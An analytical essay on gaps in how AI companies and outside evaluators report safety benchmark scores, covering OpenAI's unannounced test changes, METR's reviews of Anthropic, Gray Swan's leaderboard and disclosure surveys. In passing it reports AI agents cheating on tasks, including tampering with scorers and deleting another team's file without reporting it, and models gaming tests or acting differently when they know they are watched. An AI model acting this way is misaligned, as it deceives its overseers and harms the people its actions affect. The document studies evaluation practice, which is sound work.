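Readers can sometimes tell from the scores that a test's items have changed. A test with n pass-or-fail items can produce only n + 1 different scores. In the November and December cards, OpenAI's extremism scores below 1.000 were 0.922, 0.978 and 0.989, which match 83, 88 and 89 out of 90. In its cards from April to August 2026, the scores below 1.000 were 0.906, 0.925, 0.943, 0.962 and 0.981. These match 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 out of 53, and none of them is possible with 90 items. A much larger test could also produce these five scores, but it would be a strange coincidence if they all matched consecutive scores on a 53-item test. OpenAI seems to have either removed about two fifths of the extremism test's items or replaced it with a smaller test. Its only notice was a general remark in the February card that it was "continually improving" its disallowed-content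 tests and categories.

Usually only the developer can confirm how a test was run. xAI, for example, disclosed that earlier refusal tests it had publicly described as "multilingual" had run only in English. OpenAI announced its jailbreak filter in December but was probably already using it in November.

### OpenAI's disallowed-content tests

In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI reported results on two sets of disallowed-content tests, the nearly saturated Standard set and the new Production Benchmarks. The main table of the November card no longer included the Standard results. OpenAI announced and explained the replacement, but both sets are private. Willison called the November card "somewhat frustrating" for reporting results on an internal benchmark.

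The category for non-violent wrongdoing can be traced over the longest period. Its label changed from "illicit/non-violent" in November to "Illicit" in December, and has been "nonviolent illicit behavior" since March. The scores in the table are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.1 Instant has the same score, 0.853, under the first two labels, which suggests that they refer to the same test.

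| Card | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 0.853 | 0.860 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.827 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 3, 2026 | 0.656 | – | 0.832 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 5, 2026 | – | 0.837 | – | 0.923 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | – | 0.990 | – | 0.993 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 0.907 | – | 0.947 | – |
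| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | – | 0.990 | – | 0.993 |

GPT-5.1 Thinking's failure rate fell from 16.3% in March to 1.0% in April. GPT-5.1 Instant's results got much worse between December and March, then improved to their best level yet. OpenAI says in these cards that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly" from the launch figures, but the 15-point change for GPT-5.1 Thinking is larger than that wording suggests.

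These changes undermine two claims of progress. In the March card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement over GPT-5.2 in this category, from 0.923 to 1.000. Seven weeks later GPT-5.2's score was 0.993, which reduced the improvement from 7.7 points to 0.7. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant. The simple average of the eight categories is slightly lower for GPT-5.3 (0.905 against 0.909), so OpenAI must have weighted the categories. The newer model was ahead in only two of them, by 2.1 points on self-harm and 26.5 points on non-violent wrongdoing. By May its lead on non-violent wrongdoing was 2.0 points.

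All four older models' scores in this category improved between the March cards and the next ones. A change to the items, the policy or the grader is a simpler explanation than a change to the models, because OpenAI would have had to update each model in a way that helped with this category. But OpenAI reserves the right to use later versions of its models and gives no version for any column, so it is unclear from the record whether the test or the models changed.

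The violent content scores suggest that the test changed. In March, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.855 and 0.909, which match 47 and 50 out of 55 and are impossible with 65 items. GPT-5.4's score in the same row was 0.831, which matches 54 out of 65 and is impossible with 55. In April, the two older models scored 0.800 and 0.877, which match 52 and 57 out of 65. OpenAI seems to have tested GPT-5.4 on a newer, larger set in March, printed its score beside the older models' scores from a smaller set, and then reported the older models' scores on the newer set in April. Alternatively, missing responses could have reduced the number of items counted for the older models in March. Either way, the three March scores probably aren't based on the same items.

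In May, OpenAI renamed the category in this same row from "violence" to "gore" and said that the underlying test was unchanged. The July card supports this, because its scores under the new name are still consistent with a 65-item test.

### A change announced but only partly re-run

In the July card, OpenAI repeats that it has combined the hate and harassment categories. Despite this announcement, the table is misleading because it has a single row called "Hate".

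| | Hate, April | Harassment, April | Merged "Hate", July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.927 | 0.810 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.943 | 0.790 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.868 | 0.822 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.982 |

If OpenAI had pooled the two sets, each merged score would lie somewhere between the two April scores. Instead, the three oldest models have exactly their old hate scores. GPT-5.5's score went up to 1.000, presumably in part because OpenAI had dealt with the translation requests. The merged scores for the newer models in July and August all fit a set of 57 items, and the scores of the three oldest models do not. (The nearest possible values to 0.943 are 0.930 and 0.947.)

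OpenAI probably re-ran GPT-5.5 on the merged test and carried over the other three models' scores from the old one. The apparent improvement from GPT-5.4's 0.943 to Sol's 0.982 may therefore come entirely from the change of test. The other rows have the same problem, because every score for those three models equals its April value to three decimal places.

On violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 scored 0.979 at its April launch and 0.940 when it was re-run in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934, which is 0.045 below GPT-5.5's launch score but only 0.006 below its re-run score. The same row lists GPT-5.4 at 0.971, which makes Sol look considerably worse than GPT-5.4, and the table has no note that the 0.971 may come from an earlier test.

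### The strongest case for a silent change

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for the models in ChatGPT, comes closest to ruling out a change in the model. It has separate columns for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, alongside one labelled just "GPT-5.5 Instant", which should therefore describe the model as it was at launch.

That model scored 0.827 on hateful content at launch and later scored 1.000. OpenAI doesn't specifically explain the change, but it did publish some relevant information. It described the translation problem in April, announced the merger in May, and warns beside the August table that tests change.

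Scores on the image test for self-harm moved in the opposite direction. Between the May and August cards, GPT-5.5 Instant fell from 0.982 to 0.868, a sevenfold rise in failures, and GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 0.993 to 0.871. The similar drops suggest a harder test or a stricter grader. OpenAI mentions neither and concludes that the new GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.923, is "on par" with GPT-5.5 Instant. A reader who compared Sol's score with GPT-5.5 Instant's May score would think that Sol failed about four times as often.

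This is the best-supported unannounced change in the series, though the reasoning level used in the later test is unclear. In August, OpenAI said it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning level offered to users. In May, it said that GPT-5.5 Instant runs at low effort in the product, but it didn't give the level used for the image test. If that level was higher, the change of setting could explain the drop. OpenAI could have settled this by giving the effort level for each column.

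The test had probably changed once before. In December, OpenAI admitted to grader errors and promised to fix them. In March, GPT-5.1 Thinking's score rose from 0.936 to 0.987 and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 0.941 to 0.997. These increases are consistent with the promised fix, though OpenAI didn't say in March that it had fixed the grader.

### Anthropic's harmless response rate

The same questions apply to Anthropic's cards on a smaller scale. Claude Fable 5's failures on claude.ai fell from about 15 per thousand in the July card to 5 in the September card. Anthropic attributed differences of this kind to "routine evaluation updates".

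The phrase could refer to new requests, a different grader, revised rules or a change to the site's system prompt, which is part of this test and which Anthropic edits. If a new prompt caused the change, people using Fable 5 on claude.ai got fewer harmful answers in September than in July, whereas a more lenient grader would have changed the score but not the answers.

Anthropic was more specific about its test against an automated attacker and listed its changes to the tasks. Such a list shows readers what changed and why, unlike the phrase "routine evaluation updates".

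### Astra's warning and change log

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says that "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time", so scores from previous cards that don't appear in the current table should "generally not be considered directly comparable". A version of this warning first appeared in the July card. The Astra card also keeps the older sentence saying that values may vary slightly.

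The warning is accurate and useful, but it doesn't distinguish between categories. Readers can't tell when one category's test is unchanged and another's has new items and a new grader, so they have to discard both comparisons. The warning also implies that scores within one table can be compared, but the July row for hate makes that doubtful.

The Astra card also describes the main measure differently. Earlier cards called it "not_unsafe" and checked the model's output, while the Astra card calls it the "safe completion rate" and checks the model's "response and actions". This might be only a new name, since most of these conversations involve no actions. Or the graders may now fail a model that writes a harmless reply after doing something harmful with a tool.

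OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of the Astra card, with six entries from its first month. Some entries let a reader reconstruct more than others do.

The most informative entry concerns the alignment tests, which measure, for example, whether the model stays within the limits of its task. On September 22, OpenAI added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for which it had updated some of these tests. It left Astra's original results in the body of the card, with a note about the update, and put Astra's results on the updated tests in the appendix. Readers can therefore compare Astra with Sol and Luna on the updated tests, and with earlier models on the original ones.

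The HealthBench correction of the same day is harder to use. The log lists the test, the model and the cause, a misconfigured run, but neither the old scores nor the new ones. OpenAI replaced the figures in the text of the card. Astra's corrected length-adjusted score is only 1.8 points above GPT-5.5's, so the error could have changed which model scored higher. Checking this requires a copy of the card from before September 22.

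On September 9, OpenAI revised its section on models that reason about how they will be graded. It had good reason to, because the old text didn't distinguish between a model that only thinks about its grader and one that acts on those thoughts to defeat the purpose of the test. "To reduce confusion", OpenAI also removed a chart comparing models on an earlier measure, but the log doesn't preserve the chart. The same day, it added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training the model. This information is important for judging whether a good score reflects general behaviour, and the card lacked it for its first six days.

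In other documents, readers have to find the differences themselves. The web version of the GPT-5.3 Instant card includes a sentence that the PDF lacks. It says that OpenAI tested the version shipped on February 26, 2026, and ran earlier models in their latest versions as of that launch. Readers need this information to rule out a changed snapshot. It is unclear whether OpenAI added the sentence later or published two different texts from the start.

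Updates are also becoming harder to follow across documents. OpenAI's index page, *Deployment safety*, lists an October 2026 update covering GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate addendum for Luna dated October 29. Including the September appendix to the Astra card, Luna's safety record is spread across three documents from a period of about five weeks. Anyone quoting a score for "GPT-6 Luna" therefore needs to give the document and its date.

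## What outside evaluators disclose

When a score differs between two cards, usually only the developer can confirm whether the test or the model changed. An outside evaluator could also confirm this if the developer showed them enough. Outside evaluators' results reach the public in four ways, and the developer controls a different part of the process in each.

| Route | Who chooses the test | Who controls access | Who writes the text |
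|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the developer's card | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Developer | Developer |
| Evaluator's own report | Evaluator | Developer, for unreleased models and internal data | Evaluator, though the developer may have a right to cut or veto |
| Public leaderboard | Evaluator | Developer sets the terms and filters, but any customer can run the model | Evaluator |
| Review of the developer's evidence | Developer | Developer | Reviewer, though the developer may have a right to cut or veto |

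OpenAI wrote the passage reporting Gray Swan's prompt injection results for GPT-6 Astra and did not state whether GPT-5.6 Sol had its safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs a public leaderboard, where it writes the text itself.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, publishes its own reports as well as reviews. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

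### The same evidence in two documents

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. One section of the August 2026 report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to a private version of that report and to extensive internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions.

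| Source | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though a figure above 2 "seems plausible" |
| METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |

These statements are compatible, but "not yet by a factor of 2" would also fit a 1.3-fold speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

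Unlike speed-up estimates, cybersecurity benchmarks have test items and a grader to compare, and two documents on them differ a good deal in what they report. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the Cybench hacking test as "saturated" and reported pass rates near 100%, but didn't report an audit for cheating, as Kouremetis (2026) points out in *Every Model Cheats*. Kouremetis, writing for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs.

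That total is one run per model, task and prompt, so each model's pass rate under a given prompt is based on only 23 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Publishing both rates lets readers decide whether a cheated pass should count. Anthropic's own figure may be sound, since the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs, but readers can't tell without an audit.

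An outside reviewer may accept a developer's conclusion but reject the evidence for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risk from models automating research, which relied partly on a survey of how people at Anthropic used its models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and it criticized the survey's small sample and wording. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because it had evaluated the model itself. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A statement that METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment would be true, but it would omit these objections to the evidence.

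Reviews also need to identify the version of the document they cover. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

### One test for many developers

A leaderboard makes companies easier to compare because one evaluator runs the same test on all their models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on December 1, 2026, covers 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

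Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

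| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If the score is a simple average across the 25 scenarios, each scenario makes up 4% of it. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The two Claude models tied at 4.1% could therefore behave quite differently. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment as well as for each model, so readers can partly check this.

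The number of runs is harder to work out. One variant per scenario would give 125 runs per model, but then a cheating rate of 4.1% would be impossible, because five cheating runs make 4.0% and six make 4.8%. Some scenarios therefore probably have several variants.

Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is just above that range, but that rate also has a margin of error, so the test may not distinguish the two models. It clearly distinguishes both from Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

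Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This also prevents readers from judging whether a scenario is fair or whether an agent really cheated. The tracker's front page doesn't name a grader and refers readers to a separate methodology page. The front page and Faisal's account describe the items and the rubric but don't exactly identify them, in the terms used for developers' cards.

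The choice of scenarios can greatly change the result. In peralice's single-task experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, about eight times its 4.1% rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but it cheated much less often when told that it was in a benchmark. If Fable 5.2 recognizes Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, the 4.1% may understate how often it would cheat in real work, and keeping the test items private doesn't solve that problem.

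Gray Swan's red-teaming contests show that an evaluator's figures also need definitions. Gray Swan reports 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, for its November contest. Each user message counts as an attempt, so a conversation with 20 user messages counts as 20 attempts. Dividing by conversations would probably give a much higher rate. The front page also seems to give two totals for the models in this contest, 26 tested and 24 ranked, without explaining the difference.

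In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford combined five public benchmarks into a common safety test, *HELM Safety*, and ran it on 24 models. They complained that developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of tests, and that outsiders couldn't corroborate the results of evaluators such as METR. Their survey of earlier reporting supports the first complaint. Only 17 of the 120 possible pairings of a model with a benchmark already had a full, current result, and 16 of the 24 models had none.

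The benchmarks in HELM Safety are much easier to identify than Gray Swan's:

| Benchmark | Size | How it scores responses |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions about social bias | Multiple-choice accuracy and a bias score |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 unsafe prompts | Language-model grader |
| HarmBench | 321 unsafe prompts | Language-model grader |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 red-team attacks | Language-model grader |
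| XSTest | 450 safe or unsafe prompts | Language-model grader |

Anyone can obtain these items and run them on a new model, but developers can also train on them. Gray Swan keeps its items private, which avoids that problem but makes readers depend on Gray Swan. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by retiring some of its scenarios and publishing them with the agents' responses and the verdicts.

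### Audit cards

Knowing the test isn't enough to interpret an outside result, because what the evaluator finds also depends on the conditions of the work. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that evaluators report these conditions in a standard form, either as a separate document or inside an existing card. The form has six features:

- **Auditor identity:** the evaluators' expertise and background.
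- **Scope:** what they tested, for what purpose, and when the findings will be out of date.
- **Methodology:** how the test worked and how to interpret its scores.
- **Access and resources:** what parts of the system they could see, whether safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity:** how the developer or other client selected them, and who paid.
- **Review and communication:** whether anyone independent checked the methods, and how readers can request a correction.

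For all six, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Access and resources matter most when an evaluator finds nothing wrong. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day. A tester with two days would miss it about 90% of the time, and a tester with 60 days would miss it about 5% of the time. A finding of no serious flaws is therefore much stronger evidence after 60 days of testing than after two.

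An evaluator's independence affects both how it judges results and which results readers see. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next project has a reason to soften criticism, even if nobody asks it to. A company can also choose evaluators it expects to be lenient, or publish only the results it likes.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, from both developers and outside evaluators, on how thoroughly they covered each feature. The scale ran from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The average was 1.25 for scope and 1.15 for methodology, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored zero on integrity, and only three scored above zero on access. The scores measure reporting rather than conduct, so an evaluator with no conflict of interest would still score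 zero if it didn't report that.

Some evaluators publish general policies on their financial ties to AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. METR states that AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them for its evaluations, research and engineering. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks while testing Nvidia's models. Nvidia's results have still been unflattering, with one model showing a 94.3% rate of successful prompt injection over 15 attempts.

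### What METR was allowed to publish

Two METR publications from the autumn of 2026 show how much the terms of access can vary, even between one evaluator and one developer.

On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions. Readers can tell from these disclosures that METR checked Anthropic's reasoning and didn't investigate the underlying data.

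The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), involved far more access and estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It also reports that METR took no payment but received free tokens. Staufer and colleagues had found that earlier reports lacked these kinds of details.

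Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The findings did depend significantly on it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

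The remaining evidence supports a less certain conclusion. METR's main published measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, indicated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. Data on internal models rules that out. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

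The October review had no redactions because METR had seen so little. METR saw a great deal for the November assessment, which therefore had many redactions. To compare the two publications fairly, a reader needs to know how much access METR had as well as how much was redacted.

METR has also judged whether a developer's redactions were reasonable. It received the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6 before its March review and assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). Readers of the public version could see an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to remove the passages they couldn't read.

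### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the proposal whether or not other companies adopted it.

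On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

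Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It argues for embedded evaluators because they can examine that information and publish conclusions about it.

An outside evaluator with access to the test files and logs could also resolve many of the uncertainties in developers' cards. It could find out what Anthropic meant by "routine evaluation updates", or whether OpenAI ran every model in a table on the same items. It could also examine the model's development before the final snapshot. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model won't be enough to detect scheming, and that outsiders should inspect earlier snapshots, training environments, reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. *Evidence about risk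 should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that when a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them. Inspecting the training process would help with this problem.

Critics doubt that an embedded evaluator would be independent enough. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator's supervisors.

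METR's later conduct is some evidence against the worst version of this worry, that an outside evaluator merely endorses its host. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, METR published its opinion that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold in July, and it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. But Gyges's point about authority still applies, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

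Cotra has a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Auditors normally check standardized claims against settled rules, and research on the risk of losing control of AI has neither. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't criticize how an evaluator interpreted it or use it to develop better standards. In the November assessment, for example, METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and outsiders might have interpreted it better, or at least differently.

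Private checking and public disclosure conflict much less for an ordinary safety score. An evaluator may need to keep a dangerous request or a company's training data secret, but it can usually publish the number of items, the model snapshot, the name of the grader, the exclusions and the terms of its access. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), argues that some reporting principles should apply to all evaluators, including developers and government agencies, despite their different interests. Those details wouldn't let the public rerun a private test, but they would show readers when two evaluators had tested different things. Cryptographic checks might eventually confirm some of the undisclosed details without revealing the test items.

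*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that companies submit their internal tests to outside organizations, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the results while keeping the test items private. The proposal's precedent is Euro NCAP, a voluntary program for carmakers that has published standardized crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. The paper suggests that, until such organizations exist, AI companies agree on how to run public benchmarks and jointly publish the results for both current and retired models.

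## What surveys of disclosure have found

The gaps described so far were found in a few dozen documents, mostly by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Other researchers have surveyed disclosure more widely. One group counted missing details across about 100,000 published results, and several others read a smaller number of release documents closely.

### The Evaluation Cards study

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, carried out the largest of these surveys. On June 4, 2026, their collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organizations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results, and 10 interviews with practitioners where the main text gives 12. A difference of about 0.1% in the results doesn't affect any conclusion.)

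The collection combines three sources. Scores and run settings come from a public repository that uses the Every Eval Ever format. Its contributors convert logs from testing software, copy leaderboards and submit results directly. Benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to summarize each benchmark from its paper and online files. Facts about the models, such as release dates, come from public catalogues. Software then matches names across the sources, so that "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as the same model.

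A claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" could refer to several different measurements. Reuel and colleagues therefore replace the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | For GPT-5's 0.994 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A published bundle of benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
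| Split | Part of a benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path prevents some mistakes, such as comparing a score on advanced problems with a score on the whole test, but it has no level that identifies the exact items. The matching software also ignores capital letters, so it would probably treat the published StrongREJECT and the "StrongReject" in OpenAI's GPT-5 card as one benchmark, although their items differ.

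### What counts as missing

The study's basic unit is a combination of one model, one benchmark path and one metric. For an ordinary test, Reuel and colleagues require only two details, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of agents, they also require the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Each detail counts as 1 if the record contains it and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary test,

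**gap = 1 − (temperature × token limit)**

so a single missing detail is enough to give a gap of 1. Of the 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) had a gap.

The token limit was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. At most 96.5% lacked at least one of the two, so at least 93% lacked both. This suggests that the settings never reached the database, rather than that a tester forgot one of them. For agent tests, the plan and the limits were missing every time. Testers may have withheld them, or nobody may have started using those fields.

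Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with outside testers on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic details, and outside testers' records contained 16.6%.

Both sides of the comparison cover the same models and benchmarks, which makes it fairer than an overall average. But the results may have entered the database in different ways. Testing software logs settings automatically, while developers tend to publish tables with the settings in a nearby footnote or paragraph, where a converter can miss them. The 0.0% is therefore good evidence that developers don't supply these settings in machine-readable form, but weaker evidence that they don't state them at all.

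Some fields may be correctly left blank, such as temperature for GPT-5.2, which Gringras could not set. A developer may also have a gap by this measure even though it reports a more relevant setting, such as the reasoning effort that xAI prints beside Grok 4.6's scores.

The measure is too lenient in other ways. A result can pass without an item list, a prompt, a model snapshot or a named grader. The Every Eval Ever format has optional fields for test item identifiers and for a hash of the detailed results file, but neither affects the 96.5%. Because a score passes or fails on whether the tester gave the temperature and token limit, a score on a secret test could pass while a score on a public test with a full item list fails. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often published scores identify their test items.

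Benchmark documentation looks just as bad. Reuel and colleagues checked 28 fields, including a benchmark's purpose, data sources and known limitations, and the median benchmark had only three of them filled (10.7%).

Most of this gap seems to come from the survey's incomplete set of benchmark descriptions. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others scored 11%. The highest possible score was 93% (26 of 28 fields), because two fields were empty for every benchmark. The median mainly reflects the two thirds of benchmarks that had no matching description. A benchmark with an excellent published paper would still score about 11% if Auto-BenchmarkCards had not summarized it.

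### How often testers disagree

Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. That leaves about 900 pairs with results from several. Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement when two scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They give two rates:

- **7.2% of the pairs with several parties**, or about 65 pairs, had a disagreement on at least one metric.
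- **51.9% of 181 multi-organization metric groups**, or 94 groups, had a disagreement. Each group contains scores from different organizations for the same model, benchmark and metric.

The rates differ so much because the study found only 181 groups to compare among about 900 pairs. For most of the pairs, the organizations had presumably reported different metrics or parts of the benchmark. The 7.2% counts these pairs as having no disagreement, although there was nothing to compare. The 51.9% better indicates how often two scores conflict when they can be compared, but 181 groups are a small and probably unusual sample, since testers tend to choose popular models and benchmarks.

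Some conflicts between reported scores are large. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that range from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these two scores may be for different models.

Errors in name matching could create other false conflicts. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand, they found that the software had matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks correctly. If the errors were independent, all three names would be right for about two thirds of results. The researchers acknowledge that merging two distinct benchmarks would inflate the disagreement rate, and that splitting one benchmark in two would hide some of the overlap between testers.

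The counts also depend on how the software groups the reports. Reuel and colleagues report six models with conflicting MMLU-Pro scores in their text, but a screenshot of their website shows conflicts for 82 of 172 models on the same benchmark. They don't explain the difference. Their formula treats outside testers as a single party, which would lower the count, but the Llama example in the text is a conflict between two outside testers.

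The 5-point threshold doesn't account for chance. Suppose two testers each draw 100 questions at random from a large pool, and the model's true score is 80%. The scores they measure will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, even if they do everything else the same way.

The same threshold is often too large for safety scores. It would not flag Claude Fable 5.1's two harmless response rates, which differ by 4.86 points, even though one failure rate is eleven times the other. Comparing failure rates would suit safety tests better than using a fixed number of points.

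### What it found about safety benchmarks

Reuel and colleagues found that 0.8% of their safety benchmark results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. This finding is much narrower than the claim that outsiders check nearly all safety scores.

The survey covers results that someone added to a shared repository under a benchmark's name. Outsiders can run public safety benchmarks, and groups such as the Stanford team behind HELM Safety have run them on many models. Only the developer can supply scores for OpenAI's Production Benchmarks or Anthropic's harmful-request test, because outsiders can't run them. If a repository had 1,000 safety results, 8 of them reported only by developers, adding 500 scores from private tests would raise the developer-only share from 0.8% to 34%.

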